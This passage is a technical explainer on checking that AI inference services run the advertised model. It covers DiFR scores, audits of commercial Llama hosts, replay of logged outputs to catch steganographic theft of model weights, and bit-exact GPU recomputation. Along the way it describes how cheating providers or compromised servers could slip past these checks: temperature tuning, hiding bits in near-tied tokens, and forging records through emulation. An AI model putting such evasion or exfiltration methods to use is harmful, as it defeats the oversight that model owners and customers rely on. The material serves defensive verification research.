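Karvonen and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They ran nine configurations of each model on 2,000 prompts from a public collection of chats. They report approximately a million tokens per configuration, but the counts in the appendix range from about 380,000 to 810,000.

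The reference configuration ran on vLLM in bf16, on one H200 GPU, at temperature 1. Four others were honest but noisier. Three of them used an A100 (an older GPU), four A100s or four H200s, and the last replaced vLLM with software from Hugging Face. The other four configurations each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or a wrong seed. The verifier always used the reference configuration. This table shows how often its token matched the provider's:

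| Provider's configuration | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| One A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The paper gives a match rate of over 98% for honest providers, which holds for the two smaller models but not for every honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A match rate of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because even a wrong seed left at least three-quarters of the tokens unchanged. At most positions one token has nearly all the probability, and the noise seldom changes which token is chosen.

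Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their detectors on half of the tokens and tested them on the other half. They averaged the scores over batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens and fitted a simple classifier to separate honest batches from those with a particular fault. They also tried several caps on the scores, and a good cap could cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. The results are probably a little optimistic, because a verifier in practice has honest runs to calibrate on but may not know which fault to expect.

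The paper's main result is that 4-bit weights can be detected with an AUC above 0.999 from either 300 tokens of text or the activations of 2 tokens. Both figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, and they cover all thresholds, including those that would flag many honest providers. When the false positive rate is limited to 1%, the AUC falls to 0.977 for the text and 0.985 for the activations. Raising it to almost 1 required 1,000 tokens of text or the activations of 4 tokens. The 8-bit cache was harder to detect and needed 10,000 tokens of text or the activations of 16 tokens.

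Activations need so few tokens because each one gives a measurable distance. When only the text is compared, a token that matches the verifier's choice reveals nothing, and even with 4-bit weights more than nine in ten tokens match. Token-DiFR therefore works best on batches that span many replies, which can help a provider that cheats on only some of them. If a tenth of the replies come from the 4-bit model, the average score rises by only a tenth as much as if they all did, and a verifier who pools all the replies will need roughly a hundred times as many tokens to detect the change. Activation-DiFR can check each reply separately. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high, since Activation-DiFR verifies the forward pass precisely and Token-DiFR verifies the sampling.

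On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR could not detect the smallest faults when the pool of honest runs included different GPUs. At temperature 1.1, 99% of the tokens matched, more than in an honest run on an A100. The strict AUC stayed at chance even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect this change. Mixture-of-experts models may be noisier because a rounding difference can send a token to another subnetwork, but Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the architecture or the software caused the extra noise.

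The DiFR paper also simulated a sampling bug of the same general kind as one Anthropic found in 2025. For 1% of tokens, the software ignored the logits and chose at random among the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. On Llama, Token-DiFR detected both versions fairly quickly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores failed to detect the top-2 version, because the few bad tokens were hidden by thousands of ordinary small differences. Using only the most extreme scores fixed this, giving an AUC of 1 at 10,000 tokens.

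### When the seed is not available

Many providers do not let customers control the random numbers. A verifier can then use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives each token in the reply. Unlikely tokens have high values, so text from the wrong model usually has a higher average. In the example above, "blue" has a cross-entropy of 0.64 and "grey" 0.74, so "blue" looks slightly more plausible even though the seed rules it out.

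Cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some faults, such as quantization, and it is easy to evade. Storing Llama's weights in 4 bits raised the average cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56, because the altered model more often chose tokens to which the original gave a low probability. A provider can cancel this increase by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often. When Karvonen and colleagues did this, cross-entropy became little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights, because a likely token is not always the one that the seed selects.

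Other statistical checks probably have the same weakness. Jaghouar and colleagues looked for a cluster of improbable tokens in the work of INTELLECT-2's contributors, but a contributor could have shrunk that cluster by lowering the small model's temperature. Black-box tests that compare whole distributions of answers are also vulnerable to this kind of tuning.

Cross-entropy detected one change that Token-DiFR's average score missed, a temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which directly raises average cross-entropy. But cross-entropy also varies with the subject of the text. A list of consecutive numbers has a lower cross-entropy than a list of random numbers, even if the model generated both correctly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest running several detectors side by side, which takes little extra computation once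 the verifier has the logits.

### An audit of commercial providers

At temperature zero the noise drops out of the formula, and the verifier only has to check whether each token has the highest logit. Customers can do this today without the provider's help if the model's weights are public. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B and collected about half a million tokens from each. For comparison, they ran the model themselves, separately in bf16, with 8-bit weights, with an 8-bit KV cache and with 4-bit weights.

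Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 model and the 8-bit cache, which fitted the near-bf16 service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8-bit weights and scored close to the 8-bit model. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older Llama prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. Karvonen and colleagues concluded only that these companies were running a different specification, and did not accuse anyone of cheating.

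The documentation for *token-difr*, a software package that automates such audits, puts the cost of checking a provider at less than $0.02. It also reports that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights typically lowers the match rate by 1 to 3 percentage points, as does converting the reply from text back into tokens, which can split words differently. A different system prompt lowers it by 5 to 20 points, and a different model by 20 or more. An auditor can easily spot a different model, but can't tell mild quantization from a harmless conversion error by the match rate alone.

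By default, the package uses another commercial host, Fireworks, as its reference, so the auditor has to trust Fireworks or check it against the model developer's own service or a local copy. A dishonest provider could also serve the genuine model only at temperature zero and use a cheaper one for all other requests. Ordinary traffic remains unverified until providers agree on how to handle seeds.

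If a model's weights are secret, its customers cannot use either method. The model's owner can still use them to look for faults in its own service, as could an outside auditor with access to the weights. As with TOPLOC, a match supports the identity claim only if the verifier knows that the reference weights are the advertised ones, and neither method gives evidence about completeness.

### Who decides what counts as honest

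A detector's results depend on which runs the verifier treats as honest, which is partly a matter of choice. Hugging Face's software ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the correct weights and full precision, so it was honest by most standards. But its results differed from the reference at least as much as those of vLLM with an 8-bit cache, and counting its runs as honest made the 8-bit cache difficult to detect. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the main analysis because they considered such differences too large to count as noise. They say it is "ultimately up to the end user" to decide which differences are acceptable.

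*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports the same problem in detecting sabotage. An attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision but turns malicious when someone converts it to 4 bits, for example by writing insecure code. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR flagged both the sabotaged models and honest 4-bit ones. The paper counts the honest ones as false alarms, though a customer who had paid for full precision would want to know about them. Comparing each 4-bit service with a clean 4-bit baseline removed the false alarms and still caught every sabotaged model in the tests. To use this method, the verifier needs to know that the provider is allowed to use 4 bits.

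Providers benefit when a verifier counts a wider range of setups as honest. Each noisy setup added to a common pool lets every provider deviate further from the reference without being flagged, including those whose hardware would have matched it almost perfectly. A verifier could calibrate separately for each type of hardware and software, but it would then need more honest runs and would have to trust what the provider declared about its equipment.

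Karvonen and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The verifier picks a known alteration, such as an 8-bit cache or a small change in temperature, measures how far it moves the scores, and accepts any deviation up to that size. A contract could state this limit, so customers would know how much deviation they had agreed to accept. But a provider with very accurate hardware could then quietly switch to an 8-bit cache, keep the savings, and still pass the check.

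## Replaying logged outputs to detect stolen model weights

An AI company may need to check its own servers as carefully as an outsider would, because an intruder who takes over a server running a secret model may try to send out the model's weights. In November 2025 Rinberg and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DiFR, proposed a way to detect this. The company logs everything its servers send to customers and replays a random part of it on a machine it trusts. The company is its own verifier, so it already has the weights, the software and the seeds.

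The defender's main advantage is that weights are very large files. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed using this by capping how much data can leave a data centre. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) that a 10 GB cap stops anyone from stealing more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 as part of its security measures.

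But the cap has to be high enough to let through the replies that customers pay for. *Text compression can help secure model weights*, a 2026 article about the same research, assumes that a large AI company sends out about 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model is about 1 TB. A cap set just above normal traffic would then delay a thief by only about a day.

A thief could send out the weights using steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content. A model usually has several plausible ways to continue a sentence, so a compromised server could encode data in its choices while an accomplice posing as a customer collects the replies. Rinberg and colleagues' defence works because fixing the seed removes nearly all of the server's freedom to choose. When they replayed a reply with the seed fixed, over 98% of the tokens came out the same.

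### What the company has to log and trust

The log must record the full input and output of each request, the random seed, the sampling settings such as temperature, and references to the exact model release and code version. If any of these were missing, the verifier could not tell a tampered reply from an unaltered one produced under different conditions.

The inference server, which runs the model, must not write this log, because a compromised server could record the reply the model should have given and send the customer something else. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a separate gateway between the server and the customers keeps the log and blocks any outgoing message that does not answer a request. The company can protect the records from later changes by adding their hashes to an append-only ledger, signed with a key that only the logging device holds. A second ledger holds hashes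 of the model's weights, so the verifier can confirm it has loaded the right release.

The company must also trust the machine that replays the outputs. It holds a copy of the weights, which makes it a target too, but it is easier to defend than an inference server. It only has to send out verdicts, so the company can restrict its connection to almost nothing. It also doesn't have to keep up with customer requests, so it can run simple code that rarely changes.

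The method also requires that nobody can predict which replies the verifier will pick, as in INTELLECT-2, and that the server cannot choose its own seeds, as with Token-DiFR.

The verifier only needs to replay a small random sample of replies. If 1% of replies have been altered to carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered reply, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. These sample sizes don't depend on the total traffic. At 2 KB per message, 1 TB a day is 500 million messages, and replaying one in 10,000 would cover about 500 altered ones a day. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one GPU could do the checking for about 200,000 inference GPUs. The verifier still has to recognise the altered replies in its sample.

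### From suspicious tokens to bits

For each token, the verifier estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose it with the recorded seed, allowing for benign numerical noise. Rinberg and colleagues call this the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. It builds on the Token-DiFR score δ, the gap by which a token fell short of the winner. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give a simple version of the formula:

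score = ln Φ(−δ / (s√2))

Here s is the amount of noise the verifier expects in each total, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A token that matches the verifier's choice has a gap of 0 and the highest possible score, ln ½ ≈ −0.69. In the earlier example, "blue" fell 0.3 short of "grey". It scores −0.88 if s is 1, which is hardly suspicious, but −4.1 if s is 0.1. The verifier therefore has to know how noisy honest servers are to interpret the scores.

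Sometimes the estimate is badly wrong. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, which ranks the tokens by their logits before the random noise is added. A token with a poor score is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top, for example in the first eight places, and "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

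Rinberg and colleagues then calculated how much information a server could hide in a reply by counting the tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, so they did not need to guess how a thief would hide data. If the verifier would accept only one token, the server can hide nothing there. If it would accept n tokens, the server can hide up to log₂ n bits, so two acceptable tokens allow one bit. Suppose that a reply has 100 tokens, and that the verifier would accept two candidates at 2 of the positions and only one at the other 98. The reply can then hide at most 2 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. With no check, the server could send any token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, would let it hide about 17 bits per token, or 1,700 bits in the same reply.

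A stricter threshold leaves less capacity for hidden data but flags more honest tokens. TOPLOC's thresholds involve the same tradeoff, but here the verifier can express the remaining capacity in bits. That capacity stays above zero as long as the check tolerates some noise, so a clean audit limits how much the server could have hidden but can't rule out that it hid something. Removing the noise, as bit-exact recomputation aims to do, would reduce the capacity of the replayed text to zero, though the company would still need the log and the replay. An easier, partial remedy is to have honest servers break near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

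### How much longer a theft would take

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model generated up to 500 tokens in response to each of 500 prompts from real chats. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the hidden capacity from a maximum of 17 bits per token to less than 0.085 (0.5%), while flagging fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens made the check only slightly weaker.

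For a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day, 0.5% is 5 GB. A thief who wanted 1 TB of weights would need

1,000 GB / 5 GB per day = 200 days

instead of one day.

This result depends heavily on the size of the weights and of the data centre's daily output. A reader of the article on text compression estimated that each is between 1 and 10 TB. With 10 TB of daily output and 1 TB of weights, the theft would take 20 days. With the sizes reversed, it would take more than five years. The thief could also compress the weights first, though this would presumably reduce their quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that compression could shorten a theft by orders of magnitude. If the weights and the daily output were the same size, stealing a copy compressed to one hundredth of the original size would take two days.

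The company can use compression too. *Text compression can help secure model weights* reports that a language model adapted to the subject can losslessly compress chat replies to about 9% of their size. The company could then lower its upload cap by the same factor, and stealing 1 TB of weights would take about 11 days even without replay. A cap also works when an intruder has falsified the log.

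The 200-fold slowdown overstates the check's benefit in one respect, because it is measured against having no check at all. A server that used all 17 bits per token would send gibberish, which a simple filter for improbable text would catch. In the DiFR tests, ordinary replies from Llama 3.1 8B had an average cross-entropy of 0.50 nats, or about 0.7 bits, per token. That is roughly the most data that natural-looking chat from that model can hide. Against this baseline, 0.085 bits is about an eightfold reduction, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models. The seed makes a bigger difference when the text is naturally unpredictable, such as a list of random numbers, because a filter for improbable text is of little use there.

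The estimate is pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the accomplice knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities, and that the server uses every acceptable choice. Rinberg and colleagues derive a limit of about 0.02 bits per token for an accomplice who cannot learn the seed. That limit assumes that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and that nobody can find prompts with many more.

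A busy commercial service may also be noisier than a research server. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and built a tree showing where the replies split. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% when they ran Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They could not see what caused the extra variation at OpenAI, but a company whose outputs varied that much would have to accept more alternatives, which would leave more room for hidden data.

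### Deciding when to raise an alarm

A false positive rate of 0.01% applies to each token, so an honest reply of 500 tokens would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one false flag. 250 such replies would contain 12 or 13 false flags on average. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many flags should trigger an investigation.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest policy, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token, on four models with simulated streams of 250 replies. Depending on the model, the alarm went off in 98% to 100% of the honest streams. For one of the two kinds of simulated leak, the policy also missed every stream, because it classed the altered tokens as suspicious rather than dangerous.

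The paper's own method gathers evidence over many replies. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of honest tokens differed from the replay, and in three of the four models most honest replies contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch is weak evidence. Rounding causes mismatches mostly when candidate tokens are nearly tied, so the monitor also considers how far ahead the winning token was.

The monitor then works like a gambler betting that the server is dishonest. Suppose that 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch with at least a certain gap. The monitor starts with 1 point and multiplies its points by 2.8 after each reply that has such a mismatch, and by 0.8 after each reply that doesn't. If the server is honest, the average multiplier is

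0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the monitor can't expect to gain anything. A result from 1939, Ville's inequality, says that the chance of ever reaching 200 points in a game like this is at most 1 in 200. If hidden data makes such mismatches more common, the points tend to grow quickly. The real monitor places seven such bets, each with a different minimum gap, averages them and adjusts the stakes as it goes. It raises an alarm at 200 points. Allowing for errors in the measured honest rates, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

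No honest stream triggered this alarm in the tests. When the compromised server did not know the seed, the monitor caught the leak in all 1,000 streams for every model, typically after 6 to 14 replies. A server that knew the seed was much harder to catch. The monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every Qwen3-32B stream, but it detected no leaks from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B already had many mismatches with wide gaps, which hid the leak. The 1,000 streams for each test were reshufflings of the same 250 replies, so they are weak evidence of how much the results would vary in a new deployment.

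At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 1 TB of weights would still take well over a year. If daily output is 1 TB of text, or about 500 billion tokens, roughly 1.9 GB would leak each day. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into a few dozen replies. The defence can therefore protect large files such as weights, but small secrets need other safeguards. It is also much stronger if the company keeps the seeds out of the inference server's reach, for example by drawing the random choices on a separate machine.

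The 1% guarantee holds only while the prompts, hardware and software resemble those the company used to measure the honest rates. It also requires that the server was not compromised during that measurement. If an intruder was already leaking data, the monitor would treat the leak as normal.

### Use by AI companies

No AI company appears to have announced that it replays its production traffic in this way. Rinberg et al. thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but don't name a company. Keri Warr, who worked on both this defence and the later monitor, is at Anthropic. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes controls such as requiring a second employee to approve access to weights and restricting where anyone can store them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) lists the next edition's ten controls, which include upload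 limits but not replay. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, so the public list may be incomplete. The company also says its protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits. These are probably the attackers most capable of hiding weights in ordinary replies.

Replaying logged outputs would also reveal faults in a company's own software, including bugs like the one that made Claude choose the wrong words in 2025. Rinberg and colleagues expect this everyday use to justify building the system before weight theft becomes a priority.

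## Bit-exact recomputation: rounding errors as evidence of hardware and software

TOPLOC, DiFR and the defence against weight theft all tolerate small numerical differences, which gives a dishonest provider some room to cheat. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on auditing proprietary models, reports that recomputation in bf16 is too inexact for meaningful guarantees and that attackers can exploit the tolerance. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but would double the memory needed for the weights.

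In June 2026, Cankaya proposed a check that tolerates no numerical differences. If the verifier knows exactly how the provider's chips and software round, a rerun should give the same bits, and a single wrong bit fails the check. Different setups round differently, so the rounding errors are also evidence of which chips and software the provider used. Cankaya is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the paper won a Best Paper award at an AI governance workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

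### Random results and repeatable ones

Exact replay is impossible if a GPU's results are truly random, and some kernels that use atomic addition do give random results. In atomic addition, many units add their partial sums to the same number in memory, each as soon as its sum is ready. The hardware carries out every addition, but the order depends on details such as which units are waiting for data and whether the chip has slowed to cool off, and recording that order is impractical.

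Most variation comes from changes in batch size. For a given batch size, a kernel adds the numbers in the same order every time, so a verifier who knows the batch size can reproduce the result.

Thinking Machines had already concluded that a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions. Cankaya tested a wide range of models on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers with all determinism settings off. The prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. To compare decoding, Cankaya made the model follow the same tokens each time, so that an early difference could not change the rest of the text.

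Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as the chip type, software, quantization format, batch size and tensor parallelism (the number of GPUs that share each layer's work) stayed the same. Two versions of the A100 from different hosting companies also gave identical results. The differences between setups therefore come from the design of the chips and software, not from flaws in individual chips.

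The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, which a kernel must convert back to floating point before multiplying them. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with a conversion kernel called Marlin. With Marlin switched off, vLLM used an older kernel whose code contains atomic additions, and the results varied from run to run. Kimi K2 Thinking's results also varied, which Cankaya traced to the model's 4-bit integer weights.

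*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (October 2026) reported that two bf16 runs of the same model on NVIDIA's GH200 chip matched at only 30% of positions. The deterministic mode in PyTorch, the underlying software library, did not help. The cause was an attention kernel in a separate NVIDIA library, and disabling it made every run identical without slowing down decoding. A provider would therefore have to test its own setup before promising exact replay.

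### Where the differences come from

Some of the rounding happens inside the chip's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. A tensor core adds several products to a running total in one step. It lines them up with the largest term, cuts off any digits too small to fit in a fixed window, and adds the rest. The window's width and the number of products per step are built into the circuit, so software can't change them.

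Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out these details by giving tensor cores carefully chosen inputs. Chips of the A100's generation, called Ampere, add 16 products in two steps of eight. The H100's generation, Hopper, adds all 16 at once and keeps one more binary digit. Suppose that three of the products are

1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵

and the rest are zero. The correct sum is 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. While the 1 is in the sum, an Ampere chip drops everything smaller than 2⁻²⁴, so it returns 0. A Hopper chip has just enough room to keep the third number and returns 2⁻²⁵. A simulator based on these tests reproduced all of 100,000 random matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU.

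Special function units use built-in lookup tables to quickly approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. The results can be off by up to two units in the last binary place, and the errors differ between chip designs because the tables do. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the exponential instruction and saved the results in a 4 GB file, so the verifier can look them up without owning the chip.

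Software determines the order of additions above the level of a single tensor-core instruction. PyTorch usually uses cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. This closed NVIDIA library selects a kernel based on the shape of the matrices, and for some shapes it splits each long sum into parts that different units can add in parallel. Changing the batch size changes the shape, so it can also change the kernel and the rounding. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the library's selections, so the study queried it for each shape and recorded the results.

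Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* how to find where a closed kernel splits a sum. In one test, they set all 576 terms of a sum to zero except for a tiny number at the start and an adjacent pair, 1,024 and −1,024, further along. When the pair was in the same part as the tiny number, adding 1,024 rounded the tiny number away and the answer was 0, but when the pair was in a later part, it cancelled out separately and the tiny number remained. By moving the pair along one place at a time, they found that the kernel had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms.

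Yang and colleagues used such tests to rebuild cuBLAS's matrix multiplication, then compared their version with the original on 110,813 random matrix shapes. The two matched bit for bit on all but 60, where a bug in cuBLAS left out the end of the sum. A verifier replaying a run affected by the bug would have to copy it, because the correct answer would not match the original output.

### Imitating a GPU on an ordinary processor

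Cankaya combined these details in an emulator that runs entirely on a CPU and imitates every rounding step. The emulator covers Qwen3-4B, a small dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token). Each of the model's 36 layers has an attention block, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

The emulator exactly matched the feed-forward block's results on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, including the intermediate results. The attention block is more complicated, and Cankaya gives detailed results for it only on the A100. With a 4,000-token input, the emulator matched all 71 million numbers that Cankaya compared. It also matched a complete pass through the model on an A100, with inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

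The emulator originally imitated CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library, and the catalogue of kernels extended it to cuBLAS. The choice of library is easy to see in the results. On an L40 with 256 tokens, 71% of the numbers at one stage of the feed-forward block differed between the two libraries, typically by one or two units in the last place.

Without an emulator or the right chip, the verifier loses much of this evidence. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, a different quantization method still produced a discrepancy 27 times as large as the one caused by the change of chip, and a different attention program produced one about ten times as large. But the hardware noise hid changes in batch size, in tensor parallelism and between the two integer kernels.

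### What the provider has to record

According to Cankaya, a verifier can reproduce the numbers exactly if the provider records five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the quantization format that the provider used
3. how the provider divided the model among its GPUs, separately for prefill and decode
4. the versions of all the software, along with any custom kernels
5. the batch size at every forward pass

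The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth is one integer per pass. If a server mixes prefill and decode in the same pass, it must also record each request's phase and length. Recording this adds almost no overhead for the provider, which is why the paper's title refers to verification "without performance tradeoffs".

The list covers only the arithmetic. To check how the software picked each token, the verifier also needs the seed and the sampling settings. With those and the exact logits, only one token at each position can be correct. This removes the near-ties that let a provider hide data from Token-DiFR, and supports the generation claim more strongly.

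For a bit-exact match, the verifier has to replay the reply token by token with the recorded batch sizes, because prefill and decode usually round differently. This is slower than processing the whole reply at once with prefill.

### One hash for the whole computation

Cankaya proposes that the provider store a cryptographic hash for the verifier to compare, rather than all its activations. The hash would be of one late result, such as the last layer's hidden state at the final token of a long sequence. Nearly everything the model computed earlier feeds into those few thousand numbers. Exact replay adds no noise that would change the hash, so 32 bytes could cover a reply of any length, while TOPLOC's fingerprints grow with the text.

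This hash can reveal only changes that affect the hashed numbers, although Cankaya describes it as a fingerprint of "the entire upstream computation". Like other activation fingerprints, it would also match if the provider had merely run the genuine model over text from elsewhere, so the verifier still has to recompute the logits and replay the random choices.

Many changes to the setup also leave every bit the same. The H100 and H200 gave identical results in Cankaya's tests, so the hash can't be used to distinguish them. On the A100, versions 12.8 and 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, also gave identical results, although going from 11.8 to 12.1 had changed the hidden states by 1–5%. Putting different layers on different GPUs didn't change the results either, because the GPUs only pass finished results along.

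Yang and colleagues list several settings that change the speed of a matrix multiplication but not the order of its additions, such as the size of the output tile that each unit works on. *Detent* reports that 18 configurations of one Qwen kernel matched a reference configuration exactly. In an attention kernel for another model, however, changing the tile width altered 31 of 32 log-probabilities. This difference between the kernels was not visible in the source code and had to be measured. A provider could therefore switch to a faster kernel that happens to give the same bits, and use the time it saves for undeclared work.

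The emulator produced an A100's exact results on a CPU, so even a particular chip's rounding errors can be forged. Matching bits therefore prove only that the computation used the A100's arithmetic, not that it ran on an A100. Emulation is much too slow to save a provider money on ordinary traffic, but it might be practical for forging a few important records.

### Hidden requests and batch-invariant kernels

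Unlike the approximate methods, exact replay gives some evidence about whether the operator declared every request. If the operator adds an undeclared request to a batch, the batch gets bigger, which can change the rounding of every declared reply in it. A verifier who replays one of those replies with the declared batch size would then get different bits.

Rounding errors don't always show what batch size was used. During decode, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results, though this became rarer as the text got longer. During prefill, batch size had no effect on the results above about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the results in Cankaya's tests. If the operator runs the hidden work as a separate batch, it leaves no trace in the declared replies.

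With batch-invariant kernels, the provider no longer has to record the batch size, but the verifier can't detect it from the outputs. Cankaya points this out and suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on whatever the verifier wants to check.

For a customer who only wants to know which model produced a reply, batch-invariant kernels are better. *Detent*, for example, fixes its choice of kernels before the server starts. For each of three models, all 512 sampled replies came out the same when *Detent* repeated them in different batches. They also matched when it processed the finished text in one pass, so a verifier could use prefill again.

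Whether providers adopt such kernels depends largely on what they cost. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives figures for the first deterministic mode in SGLang. The estimates measure different things:

| Source | Measurement | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Matrix multiplication alone, compared with cuBLAS | about 20% slower |
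| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Whole server, time for 1,000 requests | 26 seconds became 55, then 42 after improvements |
| LMSYS, 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode, total time | 34% longer on average |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026 | Custom kernels for training and inference | "minimal", with no overall figure |
| *Detent*, 2026 | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, time per token | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long |
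| *Detent*, 2026 | *Detent* in the same programs, time per token | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long |

Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines' approach reduces throughput by about 20%, but that figure is for matrix multiplication only. The whole server took 62% longer even after the improvements. The highest slowdown figures for the built-in modes come partly from heavily loaded servers, where requests queue up when a program runs more slowly.

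*DeepSeek-V4* explains how its developers limited the slowdown. They replaced cuBLAS with their own library and mostly stopped splitting the sums in matrix multiplication. For attention, they wrote two kernels that add in the same order, one for when the GPU is full and one that spreads a single request over several units when it is not. *Detent* instead keeps most of the existing fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. It has to be tuned for the expected traffic, and on one workload a poorly suited setting took four times as long as the right one.

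At least one company already sells inference that anyone can replay exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that fixes the whole hardware and software stack and attaches a cryptographic receipt to each reply, so others can rerun the request under the same conditions. The paper reports a negligible loss of speed.

AI companies also have their own reason to want exact results. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another uses them for training, and rounding differences between them can ruin the training run. In one of *Detent*'s tests, the reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with ordinary kernels, while a run with matching kernels stayed stable and reached 0.84.

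### How many records to check

Exact replay is slow, especially on a CPU, so the verifier would check only a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because each check has a probability of 1 − p of hitting a true record, and the verifier misses the fraud only if every check does so. Suppose that 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200. The probability that all 3,200 are true is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 0.04, so the verifier catches at least one false record with a probability of about 0.96.

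A provider that falsifies only 0.01% of its records has a 73% chance of passing the same audit. But if the verifier repeats the audit every day and the provider keeps cheating, the chance of catching it reaches 96% after ten days.

The formula assumes that checking a false record always detects it. If half of the false records involve batch sizes that give identical bits, only 0.05% of all records are detectably false, and the probability in the first example falls from 96% to 80%.

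It also assumes that the checks are independent, which might not be true of Cankaya's own example. The 3,200 sequences there come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsifies whole batches, so that one batch in a thousand is entirely false, the verifier has only 50 chances to hit one, and

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The probability of detection is then 5% instead of 96%. The verifier could avoid this by taking one sequence from each of 3,200 different batches. That should be possible because only the size of the batch, not the content of the other requests, affected a sequence's numbers.

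The amount of computation looks manageable. Cankaya assumes sequences of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The raw arithmetic for 3,200 sequences would take about three modern server CPUs one day. Emulating the rounding takes at least ten times as much work, so it would need about 30 CPUs. Longer sequences and larger samples could raise the number of CPUs into the thousands.

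### Models and chips the emulator does not cover

The emulator has so far reproduced only a dense model, but most leading models are mixtures of experts. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when Cankaya reran them on the same GPUs. Cankaya also read the code that assigns tokens to experts in a Qwen model and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but has not built a mixture-of-experts version of the emulator.

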